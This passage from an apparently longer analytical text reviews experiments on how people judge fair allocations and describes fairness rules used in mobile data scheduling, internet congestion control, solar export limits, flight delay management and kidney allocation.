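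Participants in the 60-country study made real decisions about other people's money, but the students in Bonn and the applicants in Jerusalem knew that nobody would receive anything. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested whether real stakes change people's choices. They showed 1,602 American adults pairs of workers, described by age, gender, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and asked them to redistribute the earnings within each pair. Half of the respondents learned that one of the workers was real and that one respondent's choice would set that worker's pay for a month, between $500 and $5,700.

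The two groups gave nearly identical answers. On the five questions that everyone answered, the average share given to a worker differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. Respondents also couldn't tell which worker was real, even with a $5 reward for guessing correctly. However, each had only about a 1 in 800 chance of making the decision that counted, and Hufe and Weishaar acknowledge that a smaller amount with a higher chance might produce different results.

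A week later, the 44% of respondents who came back answered some of the questions again. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.56, which is typical for surveys of preferences. A regulator can therefore put more trust in the average answer of a large group than in any one person's answer. The respondents were dividing other people's pay, so the experiment can't show whether they would give the same answers if their own money were at stake.

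## Experiments: what people accept when they have a stake

Unlike the judges in the questionnaires, Ann and Ben have a stake in the choice of rule. The egalitarian rule gives each of them 60 points, while proportional fairness gives Ann 50 and Ben 75. Ann could argue that the egalitarian rule is fairer because it leaves them equally well off. Ben could reply that proportional fairness would help him by a larger percentage than it would hurt Ann, and would raise the total. Envy-freeness can't settle the argument, because no one envies anyone under either rule.

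Both arguments are reasonable, but each favours the person making it. A regulator can't easily tell how much of the disagreement is about fairness and how much is about the 10 points at stake for Ann and the 15 for Ben.

### Bargaining for money

In addition to their Bonn questionnaire, Herreiner and Puppe had people bargain for real money. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2004) describes sessions with 204 participants, most of them students. Pairs had ten minutes to divide four indivisible goods, and groups of three had twelve minutes to divide three goods and some money. Participants exchanged proposals and messages anonymously by computer. In most rounds, the screen showed what every bundle was worth to each person. Participants earned about €9 on average, and a group that failed to agree earned nothing in that round.

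Six of the two-person problems show how much envy-freeness mattered. Each includes one division with payoffs 1 point apart and another with payoffs 17 points apart. In three of the problems, the nearly equal division is envy-free and the unequal one is not. In the other three, the reverse is true. The table shows payoffs from one problem of each type.

| Which division is envy-free? | Nearly equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs | Pairs choosing nearly equal | Pairs choosing unequal |
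|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearly equal one | 47, 46 | 35, 52 | 66 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| The unequal one | 46, 47 | 55, 38 | 62 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

Most pairs chose nearly equal payoffs even when one of them would have preferred the other's bundle. Herreiner and Puppe conclude from a p-value of 0.016 that envy-freeness still had some effect. But their test treats the 4 pairs in the second row as an exact benchmark, although that number also comes from a sample. Fisher's exact test, which allows for this, gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence for an effect is fairly weak.

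In one of the six problems, the egalitarian rule and maximum Nash welfare also select different divisions. The egalitarian rule selects payoffs of 45 and 46, which have the highest minimum, while maximum Nash welfare selects 56 and 39, which have the highest product and are also envy-free. Of 24 pairs, 22 chose the egalitarian division and one chose the Nash division.

These pairs may have wanted equality for its own sake, rather than the best outcome for the worst-off person. A companion paper that covers some of the same sessions, *Equitable Allocations in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2004), reports a problem in which pairs could take 45 points each, or 46 for one person and 75 for the other. The second division is better for both people, and the utilitarian rule, the egalitarian rule and maximum Nash welfare all select it. Of 43 pairs, 25 (58%) settled on 45 each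 and 16 chose the better division.

Envy may be a reason as well as inequality. The equal division creates no envy, but under the division with payoffs of 46 and 75, the first person would have valued the second person's bundle at 53, more than their own. The six problems above suggest that inequality mattered more than envy.

When people knew the payoffs, 92% of agreements fitted Herreiner and Puppe's idea that people start from an equal division and accept improvements that don't create too much inequality. This is weaker evidence for the idea than it sounds, because "too much" is undefined. A division of 45 each fits, and so does one of 46 and 75.

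The groups of three could use money to reduce either inequality or envy. One problem was almost the same as Problem 7 of the questionnaire, with payoffs of 45, 40 and 45 from the goods and a third person who envied the first. In the questionnaire, a minority of the students had used the money to reduce that envy, but none of the 16 bargaining groups did so. Eight groups split the 8 units of money so that everyone had 46, which was the most common agreement.

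Bargaining shows what people will accept, which may differ from what they think is fair. Each person needs the other's consent and loses everything without it, and an equal split is easy to propose and hard to refuse. Fewer than 5% of the two-person negotiations ended without agreement. Payoffs were also unusually easy to compare in the laboratory, since everyone could see them in the same currency. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that such comparisons are harder in real life. Telephone companies often don't know what a licence is worth to a competitor, but each can tell whether it would rather have the competitor's licence. Envy may therefore matter more in a spectrum allocation than it did in the Bonn experiments.

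### Judging one's own share

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked people to judge their own share instead of negotiating it. They recruited 150 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and judged ten scenarios. The participants were in five groups of 30, which differed in what they saw and were asked. Everyone received $1 regardless of their answers, so the stake was imaginary.

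Participants in the first group saw only their own share and said whether it was acceptable. Some shares were proportional, which with four pirates means at least a quarter of the total value. Others fell short but would have reached a quarter with one more item. Participants accepted 85% of the proportional shares and 78% of the nearly proportional ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. But with only 60 answers for each type, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

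Participants were much less willing to accept a share worth less than their maximin share, the value they could have guaranteed themselves by dividing the items. This suggests that people have a threshold in mind. One participant described the proportional threshold almost exactly, saying they were satisfied "as long as I received more than 25% of the total".

The other four groups saw everyone's shares. Overall, participants judged envy-free shares fair more often than proportional shares or approximations such as EF1. However, envy-free shares did significantly better than proportional ones only when the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. This question favours envy-freeness almost by definition, because no swap can give the participant more in an envy-free division. The difference was not significant when the researchers asked whether the share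 was acceptable. Proportionality may therefore be enough for people who judge their share by itself, but not for people who can see a better one and ask for it.

### Dividing the rent

The participants in Bonn and on Mechanical Turk had to imagine wanting the goods, because the researchers assigned the values. Housemates who divide rent have real preferences over rooms, and they can use money to even out differences.

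Suppose Yara and Zane rent a flat for $1,000 a month. Yara values the two rooms at $700 and $300, and Zane values each at $500. Yara should get the first room, since that gives the highest total value. If she pays *p* for it, each person's gain is the value of their room minus their share of the rent:

- Yara: 700 − *p*
- Zane: 500 − (1,000 − *p*) = *p* − 500

The division is envy-free for any *p* from $500 to $700. At $500 Yara gains $200 and Zane gains nothing, and at $700 the gains are reversed. A price of $600 gives them $100 each, which is the egalitarian choice within the envy-free range.

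Spliddit, a free website for fair division, has divided rent this way since April 2015. Its previous algorithm found an envy-free solution without trying to help the worst-off housemate, as Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017) explain in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*. The newer method first assigns the rooms so that their total value is as high as possible, then uses a linear program to find the envy-free prices that make the smallest gain as large as possible. Gal, Mash and colleagues prove that these prices also minimise the gap between the largest and smallest gains. In real cases from the site with two to four housemates, the gap was on average 9% of the rent smaller than under an arbitrary envy-free solution, and the smallest gain was 4% of the rent larger.

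To find out whether users cared, Gal and colleagues invited 344 of them to compare the two solutions for their own flats, and 46 accepted. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the housemates' names and slightly altered their values. Each participant rated both solutions from 1 to 5, once for how happy they were with their own room and price, and once for how fair the solution was to the others. The questions and solutions appeared in random order.

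One participant, whom the paper calls Hugo, saw an arbitrary solution that charged him $2,382 and left him a gain of $21, while his housemates gained $825 and $186. He commented that he seemed to be overpaying. Under the egalitarian solution, all three would gain $344.

Participants rated the egalitarian solution significantly higher on both questions, whether they had one, two or three housemates. Gal and colleagues report an average difference of more than one point in a shorter account of the study. Higher payoffs for everybody can't explain this, because the total gain is the same in every envy-free solution, and whatever one housemate saves another has to pay. Gal and colleagues think the smaller gap between housemates mattered most, and many participants' comments support this.

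The study is still limited evidence for the egalitarian rule. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and the alternative to the egalitarian solution was an arbitrary one rather than one based on a rival principle. For Yara and Zane, a price of $600 also maximises the product of their gains, so preferring it to an arbitrary price doesn't show which of the two rules someone favours.

Some people may also object to equal gains. Yara pays $200 more than Zane, partly because she told the website how much she liked her room. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that a tenant might think it unfair for a housemate to pay less simply because he has no preference.

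The website stopped working in 2022, but Procaccia, one of the study's authors, has since announced its return.

### Self-interest and judgements of fairness

Ann may support the egalitarian rule because it gives her 10 more points, because she cares more about equality than Ben does, or because she is considering different information. Experiments have found evidence for all three.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known experiments on self-interest. Two participants play an injured motorcyclist and the driver he is suing for $100,000. Both read the same evidence from a real Texas case. They then guess what a judge awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and write down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Finally, they try to negotiate a settlement, and delay costs them both money.

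The motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average than the drivers', and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher. Participants gave their answers privately and lost money if they guessed badly, so these differences were not just bargaining tactics. When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles only after reading it and making their guesses. People seem to interpret the evidence in their own favour as they read it.

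Warning participants about this bias didn't reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own guesses. But having them list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

Similar behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. When Babcock and Loewenstein's team asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs, the unions chose districts with higher salaries than the boards did. A regulator should expect telephone companies to favour principles of fairness that benefit them. A small operator may sincerely believe in raising the worst-off company, and a large one in giving more weight to companies with more customers.

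The experiments on dividing goods provide less direct evidence. According to Herreiner and Puppe, pairs in Bonn agreed more easily on payoffs of 46 and 75 when the person who would get 46 proposed them. The same proposal from the person who would get 75 may well have sounded self-serving.

Participants in the study by Hosseini and colleagues, who played pirates with imaginary treasure, mostly acted selfishly. Those who knew only their own values took 190 of 224 opportunities (85%) to swap for a better bundle, and made 8 of 289 possible swaps for a worse one. Those who also knew the others' values took 72% of their opportunities to gain at another pirate's expense, so knowing who would lose may have restrained some of them. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the first includes swaps that would also have helped the other pirate.

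Imagining a stake doesn't always have much effect. When Herreiner and Puppe asked students to imagine being the envious person in a questionnaire problem, 23% gave that person more money than the one they envied, compared with 19% in a similar problem where students acted as impartial judges. The amount of envy differed between the two problems, so even this small increase may not be due to the role.

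### How people weigh equality against efficiency

People can also disagree about fairness when self-interest has little influence on them. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, measured these differences among 1,002 adults from a US survey panel. Each participant made 50 decisions about how to divide tokens with an anonymous person, and the cost of giving varied between decisions. The computer then picked one decision at random, and both people received 50 cents per token.

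Suppose a participant could keep 50 tokens, give the other person 100, or choose any mixture in between. Someone who counts both people equally would choose as follows:

| Aim | Tokens kept | Tokens given |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0 | 100 |
| Highest product | 25 | 50 |
| Highest minimum | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A single choice reveals little, because someone who keeps 25 tokens may be maximising the product or just being generous. Fifty choices at different prices can separate selfishness from concern about equality. As giving becomes more expensive, someone who wants equal payoffs spends more of the budget on the other person, while someone who wants the highest total spends less.

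Very few people followed one of these rules exactly. Eighty-five participants almost always chose equal amounts, and 81 kept nearly everything. Only five consistently maximised either the sum or the product.

To describe everyone else, Fisman and colleagues estimated two numbers for each person. If *s* is what the participant keeps and *o* is what the other person gets, the participant is assumed to maximise

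(*αsᵖ* + (1 − *α*)*oᵖ*)^(1/*p*).

The weight *α* measures selfishness, and both people count equally when *α* = 1/2. The exponent *p* works as in the generalised means discussed earlier, where *p* = 1 corresponds to the sum, *p* = 0 to the product, and lower values move towards the minimum.

About 28% of participants had a *p* significantly above 0, so they leaned towards efficiency, and 24% had a *p* significantly below 0, so they leaned towards equality. The estimates for the remaining 47% were too close to 0 or too imprecise to classify. The median was −0.18, slightly on the egalitarian side of the product. Hardly anybody follows proportional fairness exactly, but it is close to the middle of what people want, which might make it a reasonable compromise.

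The most informative group is the third of participants whose choices were consistent with counting both people equally. Among them, 36% leaned towards efficiency and 19% towards equality. Self-interest probably does not explain this difference, since these participants did not favour themselves. Poorer participants leaned more towards efficiency than richer ones did, the opposite of what one might expect if the preference were about who benefits from redistribution.

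Age, sex, income, education and other personal characteristics together explained less than 5% of the variation in *p*. A regulator therefore can't use them to predict how consumers weigh equality against efficiency, and has to ask consumers instead.

It is less clear how stable these preferences are. Participants were fairly consistent across the 50 decisions, much more so than random choices would be, but they made all of them in one session. Their votes provide some evidence that the differences between them last. Participants who leaned towards efficiency were about 7 percentage points less likely to have voted for Barack Obama rather than Mitt Romney in 2012. This relationship appears only after adjusting for personal characteristics and state of residence, so it is only suggestive.

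### Information and wording

The same person can also give different answers depending on what they know and how they are asked. In the treasure experiment, the five groups judged their shares fair at very different rates. For the swap question, choosing to keep a share counts as judging it fair.

| What participants saw | Question | Judged fair |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only | Is it acceptable? | 69% |
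| All shares, own values | Is it acceptable? | 81% |
| All shares, others' values too | Is it acceptable? | 65% |
| All shares, own values | Keep or swap? | 34% |
| All shares, others' values too | Keep or swap? | 28% |

The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the same information, participants accepted their share in 81% of answers but turned down the chance to swap it in only 34%. A company that tells a regulator its allocation is acceptable may still demand a competitor's if given the opportunity.

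Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people find their share fairer when they can see everyone else's. The increase from 69% to 81% is weak evidence for this, because the first group also judged some very small shares that the second group never saw. The groups did not differ significantly on the types of share that both judged. There is better evidence that showing others' values reduces acceptance, which fell from 81% to 65% with the same types of share. Participants also found the task harder with this information, and perhaps the extra thought gave them more reasons to object.

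Herreiner and Puppe found a similar effect in bargaining. In some rounds, participants saw only how each person ranked the bundles, not what the bundles were worth. They seemed to treat equal ranks as a substitute for equal payoffs. But when another division gave both people something they ranked higher, only 2 of 24 pairs insisted on equal ranks. In the comparable problem with known payoffs, 58% had insisted on 45 points each. When people knew the exact payoffs, they could see the inequality and gave up money to avoid it.

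If a regulator responds to this by publishing as little as possible, participants who accepted an allocation only because they didn't know how much others gained may well withdraw their support when they find out.

People can also react differently to two allocations with identical payoffs. In one of the three-person problems from Bonn, Herreiner and Puppe gave the groups 5 units of money that they couldn't split. One assignment of the goods gave payoffs of 40, 45 and 50, and the money could raise the 40 to 45. Another gave everyone 45, and the money could raise one person to 50. Both result in envy-free allocations with payoffs of 45, 45 and 50, but 11 groups chose the first and 4 chose the second. People seem to prefer using money to reduce an inequality over using it to create one. A regulator could therefore find it easier to defend a payment that compensates someone for a poor licence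 than a bonus to one of several people with equally good licences.

The experiments suggest that a regulator would often fail to resolve Ann and Ben's disagreement by showing them the table of their utilities, because missing information is not the only source of disagreement. The motorcyclists and drivers had read the same evidence, and the American participants knew exactly what each choice would pay. Having Ann and Ben discuss the rules before they know which of them will have which values may help more, just as pairs in the lawsuit experiment settled more often when they learned their roles late. That would remove much of the reason for self-serving arguments, but they would still disagree if Ann cares more about equality than Ben does.

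## Observed practice: what operators and regulators chose

Operators have had to settle on a rule because they can't wait for people to agree on what is fair. A mobile base station may have to choose 600 times a second which phone to serve, and a donated kidney lasts only a day or two outside the body.

| System | Who chose the rule | Closest notion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | Equipment makers and operators | Proportional fairness | Phones with a weak signal stay slow |
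| Internet traffic | Authors of networking software | Very roughly egalitarian, for each connection | Opening more connections gets a user more capacity |
| Solar exports | Network companies and their regulators | Egalitarian, or in proportion to capacity | Total exports fall |
| Flight delays | The US aviation authority and the airlines | Egalitarian, for each flight | A full jet counts the same as a small plane |
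| Kidneys | The US transplant network | Waiting time, with a utilitarian element | Older patients rarely get the best kidneys |
| Course seats | The Wharton School | Limited envy, through equal budgets | Students have to report detailed preferences |

### Mobile data

The signal between a phone and a base station rises and falls from moment to moment as people move and radio waves bounce off their surroundings. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, describe how an early mobile data system, IS-856, took advantage of this. Each phone reports the data rate it could receive at that moment. Every 1.67 milliseconds, the base station sends data to the phone with the highest ratio

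*Rₖ*/*Tₖ*,

where *Rₖ* is the rate that phone *k* has just reported and *Tₖ* is the average rate it has received recently.

Serving the phone with the highest *Rₖ* would maximise total data, but a phone far from the base station might never get a turn. Dividing by *Tₖ* gives each phone its turn when its signal is good compared with its usual signal.

This ratio also explains why the scheduler is proportionally fair. Suppose the average covers about 1,000 time slots. In each slot, every phone's average falls by a thousandth, and the phone that receives data adds a thousandth of *Rₖ* to its own. The base station's choice affects only this addition, which raises the phone's average by a percentage proportional to *Rₖ*/*Tₖ*. Picking the highest ratio therefore gives the largest percentage gain, and so the largest increase in the sum of logarithms. Over many slots, these choices lead to the proportionally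 fair allocation.

Suppose a phone near the base station can receive 2,000 kilobits per second half the time and 1,000 the other half. A distant phone can receive 200 or 100, and the two signals vary independently.

| Rule | Near phone's average rate | Distant phone's average rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Proportional fairness | 875 | 87.5 | 962.5 |
| Taking turns | 750 | 75 | 825 |
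| Egalitarian | 143 | 143 | 286 |

Under proportional fairness, each phone can have half the slots, just as if the phones took turns, but each gets a sixth more data because it tends to receive data when its signal is strong. The egalitarian rule has to give the distant phone almost 93% of the slots, which reduces the total data delivered by 70% compared with proportional fairness. An operator with many distant customers would deliver much less data under the egalitarian rule.

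Choosing the period that the average covers is also a decision about fairness. Viswanath and colleagues used 1.67 seconds in their simulations. A longer period lets the base station wait for higher peaks in each phone's signal, but some phones then go longer without data. If the average covers only a few seconds, someone who has just spent ten minutes in a tunnel gets no lasting compensation.

The proportionally fair rule is still in use. *TailO-RAN* (2025) reports that most commercial schedulers are optimised variations of it, and the ratio that *Energy Efficient Downlink mMIMO Using Dynamic Antenna and Power Adaptation* (2026) gives as current practice is essentially unchanged. The main difference is that a modern base station can divide each time slot into blocks of frequencies and compare the phones' ratios for each block.

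Proportional fairness doesn't always give each phone an equal share of the blocks in the long run, though engineers often assume it does, as in *RAPID* (2026) for 5G networks. Equal shares would be like equal budgets in a market, and phones could still end up with different amounts of data. In a test described in *ALLSTaR* (2025), three phones with good signals had median rates of at least 22 megabits per second when all the phones took turns, but no more than 20 under proportional fairness, because phones with poor signals received more of the resources.

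Commercial variants can also depart from the standard rule deliberately. *TailO-RAN* gives each phone a number that an operator can adjust to change the phone's priority, and the scheduler is proportionally fair only when all these numbers equal 1. Customers can't see the numbers, so they can hardly object to them. A regulator would have to ask the operator for the numbers to find out whether it treats its customers fairly.

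### Internet traffic

When many computers send data through the same link, each has to limit its own rate. Most have traditionally used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which raises the rate steadily until packets of data go missing and then cuts it sharply. The rule runs on the users' computers, so the network doesn't need to identify the users.

TCP's designers did not start from proportional fairness. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion Control*, an annotated reading list, traces TCP's congestion control method partly to Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain. In 1989 they showed that users of a single link reach a fair division of its capacity if they raise their sending rates steadily, cut them proportionally, and all react at the same time. In 1998, Kelly and colleagues showed that similar rules lead a whole network to a proportionally fair allocation.

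Researchers describe TCP's notion of fairness in different ways. *Architectural innovation* (2012) calls its allocation approximately proportionally fair. *On-Line End-to-End Congestion Control* says this describes TCP Vegas well, because that version maximises a weighted sum of logarithms, but the more common TCP Reno maximises a different function. *Utility Optimization in Congested Queueing Networks* (2009) places TCP at 2 on the alpha-fairness scale, where 0 is the utilitarian rule, 1 is proportional fairness and infinity is the egalitarian rule. It also gives each connection a weight of 1/*T*², where *T* is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement.

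These differences matter in the earlier network with one long flow across two links and a short flow on each. If the long flow has rate *r* and weight *w*, and the short flows have a weight of 1, an alpha of 2 requires

*w*/*r*² = 2/(1 − *r*)².

With equal weights, TCP gives the long flow a rate of 0.41, between the 1/3 of proportional fairness and the 1/2 of the egalitarian rule. But packets on the longer route probably take more time. If they take twice as long, *w* is 1/4 and the long flow's rate falls to 0.26, so a remote village would get less under TCP than under either proportional fairness or the egalitarian rule.

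On a single link, without weights, proportional fairness and the egalitarian rule both give every connection the same rate. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, say that engineers design most internet algorithms with the egalitarian allocation in mind. They tested how close real services come to it by running pairs of services, including video, file-transfer and video-call services, over the same link.

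The service that did worse in each pair got on average 72% of its egalitarian share (median 84%). When two copies of the same service competed, the average was only 88%. On a 50 Mbps connection, services competing with the file-transfer service Mega averaged 63% of their share, and one got only 16%. Such results mostly surprised the companies' engineers, so Philip and colleagues see no reason to suspect bad intentions.

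Part of the problem is that different services now use different rules. CUBIC, a widely used version of TCP, cuts the amount of data it has in transit by 30% when a packet is lost. BBR, which Google developed, instead estimates the capacity and delay of the route. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among ten flows on one link. The BBR flows consistently took more than their share, especially when there were few of them.

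The cause is partly a measurement error. To estimate the delay, a BBR flow almost stops sending for a fifth of a second so that the packet queue can clear. If CUBIC packets still fill the queue, BBR overestimates the delay (by 34% in one test) and sends too much until its next measurement about ten seconds later. CUBIC then loses packets and slows down, so BBR can measure the delay correctly next time, and the cycle starts again. Scherrer and colleagues found that newer versions of BBR reduce these swings but still have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness.

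But a service's traffic rule doesn't determine how much capacity its competitors get. YouTube's video service uses BBR, yet most services competing with it on a slow connection got more than their egalitarian share, 117% on average. A video player needs a limited amount of data and can lower its picture quality when capacity is scarce. A regulator who examined only the traffic rule would misjudge YouTube.

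Google didn't need anyone's approval to use BBR. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, can recommend rules but can't enforce them. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2025), the IETF's guidance, acknowledges that CUBIC and BBR both spread without first going through the IETF. CUBIC was already the default in Linux, and carried a significant fraction of connections, years before it became a proposed standard in 2023.

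Under the guidance, engineers should weigh the harm a new rule does to other traffic, including longer delays and more lost packets, and check that it can't starve other flows. The new rule doesn't have to share capacity equally with the old ones. This is much less demanding than any of the three notions of fairness, but perhaps it is all a standards body can ask for when companies are free to ignore its guidance.

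### Connections or people

In *Flow Rate Fairness*, the network engineer Bob Briscoe (2007) objected to comparing flows at all. He argued that we owe fairness to people and organisations, and that a flow is only a transfer of data between two programs. Equal rates for flows can still give people unequal shares, because one person can open several flows.

Suppose two households share a link of 100 megabits per second. One opens a single connection and the other opens nine. If all ten connections get equal rates, the first household gets 10 megabits per second and the second gets 90. The second household can also gain by staying connected longer, because the rule divides capacity at each instant, regardless of earlier use. Briscoe pointed out that file-sharing programs were already exploiting both loopholes. Some internet providers had responded by slowing particular applications.

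His alternative, which he called cost fairness, counts how much congestion each person causes. In his example, two people send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry only 450, so a tenth of the data is lost. Over half a second, the first person is responsible for 10 kilobits of lost data and the second for 15. A provider can add up these amounts across all of a person's connections over a month and limit the total for each subscription.

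This removes the advantage of opening more connections. In Kelly's theory, each flow gets a rate equal to what its user spends on it divided by the price of capacity. If both households spend the same amount and the second splits its spending between nine connections, each connection gets a ninth of the household's share, which is still half the link. With equal congestion allowances, the result would resemble an equal-budget market among households. But Briscoe did not insist on equal allowances. He expected people to get what they paid for, and relied on Kelly's proof that this would maximise total utility.

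A year later two other network engineers, Floyd and Allman (2008), defended rough equality between flows in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, though not as an ideal. They argued that it needs no special equipment in the network or complicated contracts between providers, had worked for 20 years, and gives everyone a reasonable chance of getting some capacity. They also doubted that most people accept "you get what you pay for" as the aim of the internet, since richer users could then starve poorer users of capacity.

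Floyd and Allman conceded much of the point about loopholes, agreeing that there was no consensus on what should count as a flow and that users could break the rule for their own benefit. But they knew of no reports that unfairness had become intolerable. I find Briscoe's argument that the flow is the wrong unit convincing, and their reply mostly explains why engineers might accept it anyway.

Recent research by Philip and colleagues addresses part of the objection by calculating shares for services instead of connections, so Mega's five simultaneous flows count as one. But shares can still be unequal between people, because two people in one flat might use different numbers of services.

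The same problem can arise in any market. If each bidder in a spectrum allocation receives an equal budget, a telephone company can gain by bidding through three subsidiaries. A regulator therefore has to define who counts as a participant before applying any notion of fairness.

### Rooftop solar exports

Engineers designed local electricity networks to carry power from substations to homes. Solar panels now send power the other way, and on a sunny afternoon this can push the voltage above its safe limit. The network company then has to restrict how much power households export.

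A household at the far end of a line usually raises the voltage more than one near the substation does. Suppose the line has room for 12 units of voltage rise. Each kilowatt from the near household uses 1 unit, and each kilowatt from the distant household uses 2. The near household's panels can produce 10 kilowatts and the distant household's 7.

| Rule | Near household's limit (kW) | Distant household's limit (kW) | Total (kW) | Loss from the maximum |
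|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total export | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| Proportional fairness | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18% |
| In proportion to capacity | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 23% |
| Equal limits | 4 | 4 | 8 | 27% |

de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, review how researchers have approached this problem. Equality is by far the most common aim. Of the 24 works they classify, 23 use an egalitarian notion and 16 use one they call proportional. By "proportional" they mean that each household's share depends on its demand or the size of its panels, as in the third row, not that percentage gains and losses balance.

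The third row is also egalitarian in a sense, because it equalises the fraction exported instead of the amount. Both households export half of what their panels can produce. People with large panels tend to gain from this rule, and they may well be richer. But a household that paid for 10 kilowatts of panels could reply that a 4-kilowatt limit wastes most of its investment.

Whether an allocation is envy-free depends on what the network company treats as the good being divided. If the good is the right to export a kilowatt, the distant household envies the near one under every rule except equal limits. If the good is room for voltage rise, proportional fairness gives each household 6 units and neither envies the other. The distant household gets less use out of its share, like the long flow that needed capacity on two links.

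There are also several ways to measure what households lose. One study in the review compares schemes based on the energy a household generates, the energy it exports and its net financial benefit. The results can differ for two households with the same panels, because a household with someone home during the day can use more of its power and export less.

The parties have different interests, as de Carvalho and colleagues describe:

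- **Households with panels** want lower bills, and their interests depend on where they live. Those near the substation do best when the network maximises total exports, and lose output when it evens out the limits.
- **Households without panels** may end up paying for the network through higher bills if the others pay less towards it.
- **The network company** has to keep the voltage safe, and usually bears much of the cost of fairness through higher operating costs or less renewable power on its lines.
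- **The regulator** has to decide how much efficiency to give up, protect households from sudden increases in their bills and let the company recover its costs.

In one approach in the review, the network company uses either the efficient limits or the fair ones, depending on a preset threshold of acceptable economic benefit for itself. This resembles the threshold rules of Williams and Cookson, but the threshold protects the company rather than a patient.

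The review is better evidence of what engineers propose than of what regulators want, because only 4 of the 24 works represent regulators, while all of them include consumers. De Carvalho and colleagues find that few studies measure the price of fairness and that many invent their own indicators, which makes their results hard to compare.

Australia, where rooftop solar is very common, has gone furthest in using flexible limits, which change with network conditions. A fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year, so it wastes capacity the rest of the time. In 2021, the South Australian network company SA Power Networks began offering customers in congested areas a choice between a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts and a flexible one that could rise to 10. Project EDGE, a trial in Victoria led by the national market operator, also tested flexible limits.

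Flexible limits make the choice of rule less important because the rule affects exports only when the network is congested. In the example, if the network has room for 24 units of voltage rise, both households can export everything they produce. A regulator may therefore find it easier to get equal limits accepted if they apply for only a few hundred hours a year.

### Flight delays

When fog or storms reduce the number of planes that can land at an airport, someone has to decide which flights to delay. The cost-minimising schedules mentioned earlier mostly went unused, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

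Suppose three flights are due at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, but the airport can now accept arrivals only at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40. The first two flights carry 50 passengers each and the third carries 300.

| Order of landing | Delays in minutes | Longest delay | Passenger-minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally scheduled | 0, 10, 20 | 20 | 6,500 |
| Third flight before the second | 0, 30, 0 | 30 | 1,500 |

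Landing the large plane second reduces the passengers' total delay by more than three quarters. But if a small regional airline operates the second flight, that flight's delay triples for the benefit of a competitor's customers. An airline with mostly small planes would lose this way repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American airspace, keeps flights in their originally scheduled order. It adopted this rule, called ration by schedule, with the airlines in the late 1990s. Thomas Vossen and Michael Ball later showed that it is the leximin rule for delays, meaning that it minimizes the longest delay, then the second longest, and so on. This makes it egalitarian among flights, but not necessarily among passengers.

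The airlines can then rearrange their own flights. If one airline operates both the second and third flights in the example, it can swap their slots and achieve the full reduction in passenger delays without hurting anyone else. This is like trading from an equal split, except that an airline can make this trade alone.

The rule also removed airlines' incentive to hide delays and cancellations. Under the previous system, an airline that reported one could lose its place in the queue. The current rule uses the published timetable, so an honest report no longer makes an airline lose its slot. The Administration gave up some efficiency in assigning slots in exchange for more accurate information about which ones would be free.

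We can't infer what passengers think is fair from the airlines' acceptance of the rule. The 300 people on the third flight had no say, and many would probably have preferred the other order.

### Kidneys

In the United States, far more people are waiting for a kidney than there are donated kidneys. A national network of hospitals and other transplant organisations, which Congress established in 1984, decides who gets the kidneys. Until 2014, its rule for kidneys from deceased donors relied heavily on how long patients had been on the waiting list.

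Ranking by waiting time gives patients who have waited equally long the same priority, whether a transplant would give them 5 more years of life or 20. In the late 2000s, the network considered ranking patients partly by how many years of life they would gain, which would have been close to a utilitarian rule with utility measured in years. But older patients and people with diabetes tend to gain fewer years, so they would have lost much of their access to transplants.

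The network next considered a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys would go to the patients likely to live longest, and the rest would go mainly to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that the second part might violate the law against age discrimination, and the network dropped it.

The present system began in December 2014. It works roughly as follows:

- The network scores each kidney by how long it is likely to function, and each adult patient by how long he or she is likely to live after a transplant. The patient's score depends on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants.
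- The fifth of patients with the best scores have priority for the best fifth of kidneys.
- Waiting time remains the main factor for most other kidneys. It now counts from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list years later.
- Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority when a suitable one becomes available.

Since 2021, the network has also given priority to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, instead of using the old administrative areas.

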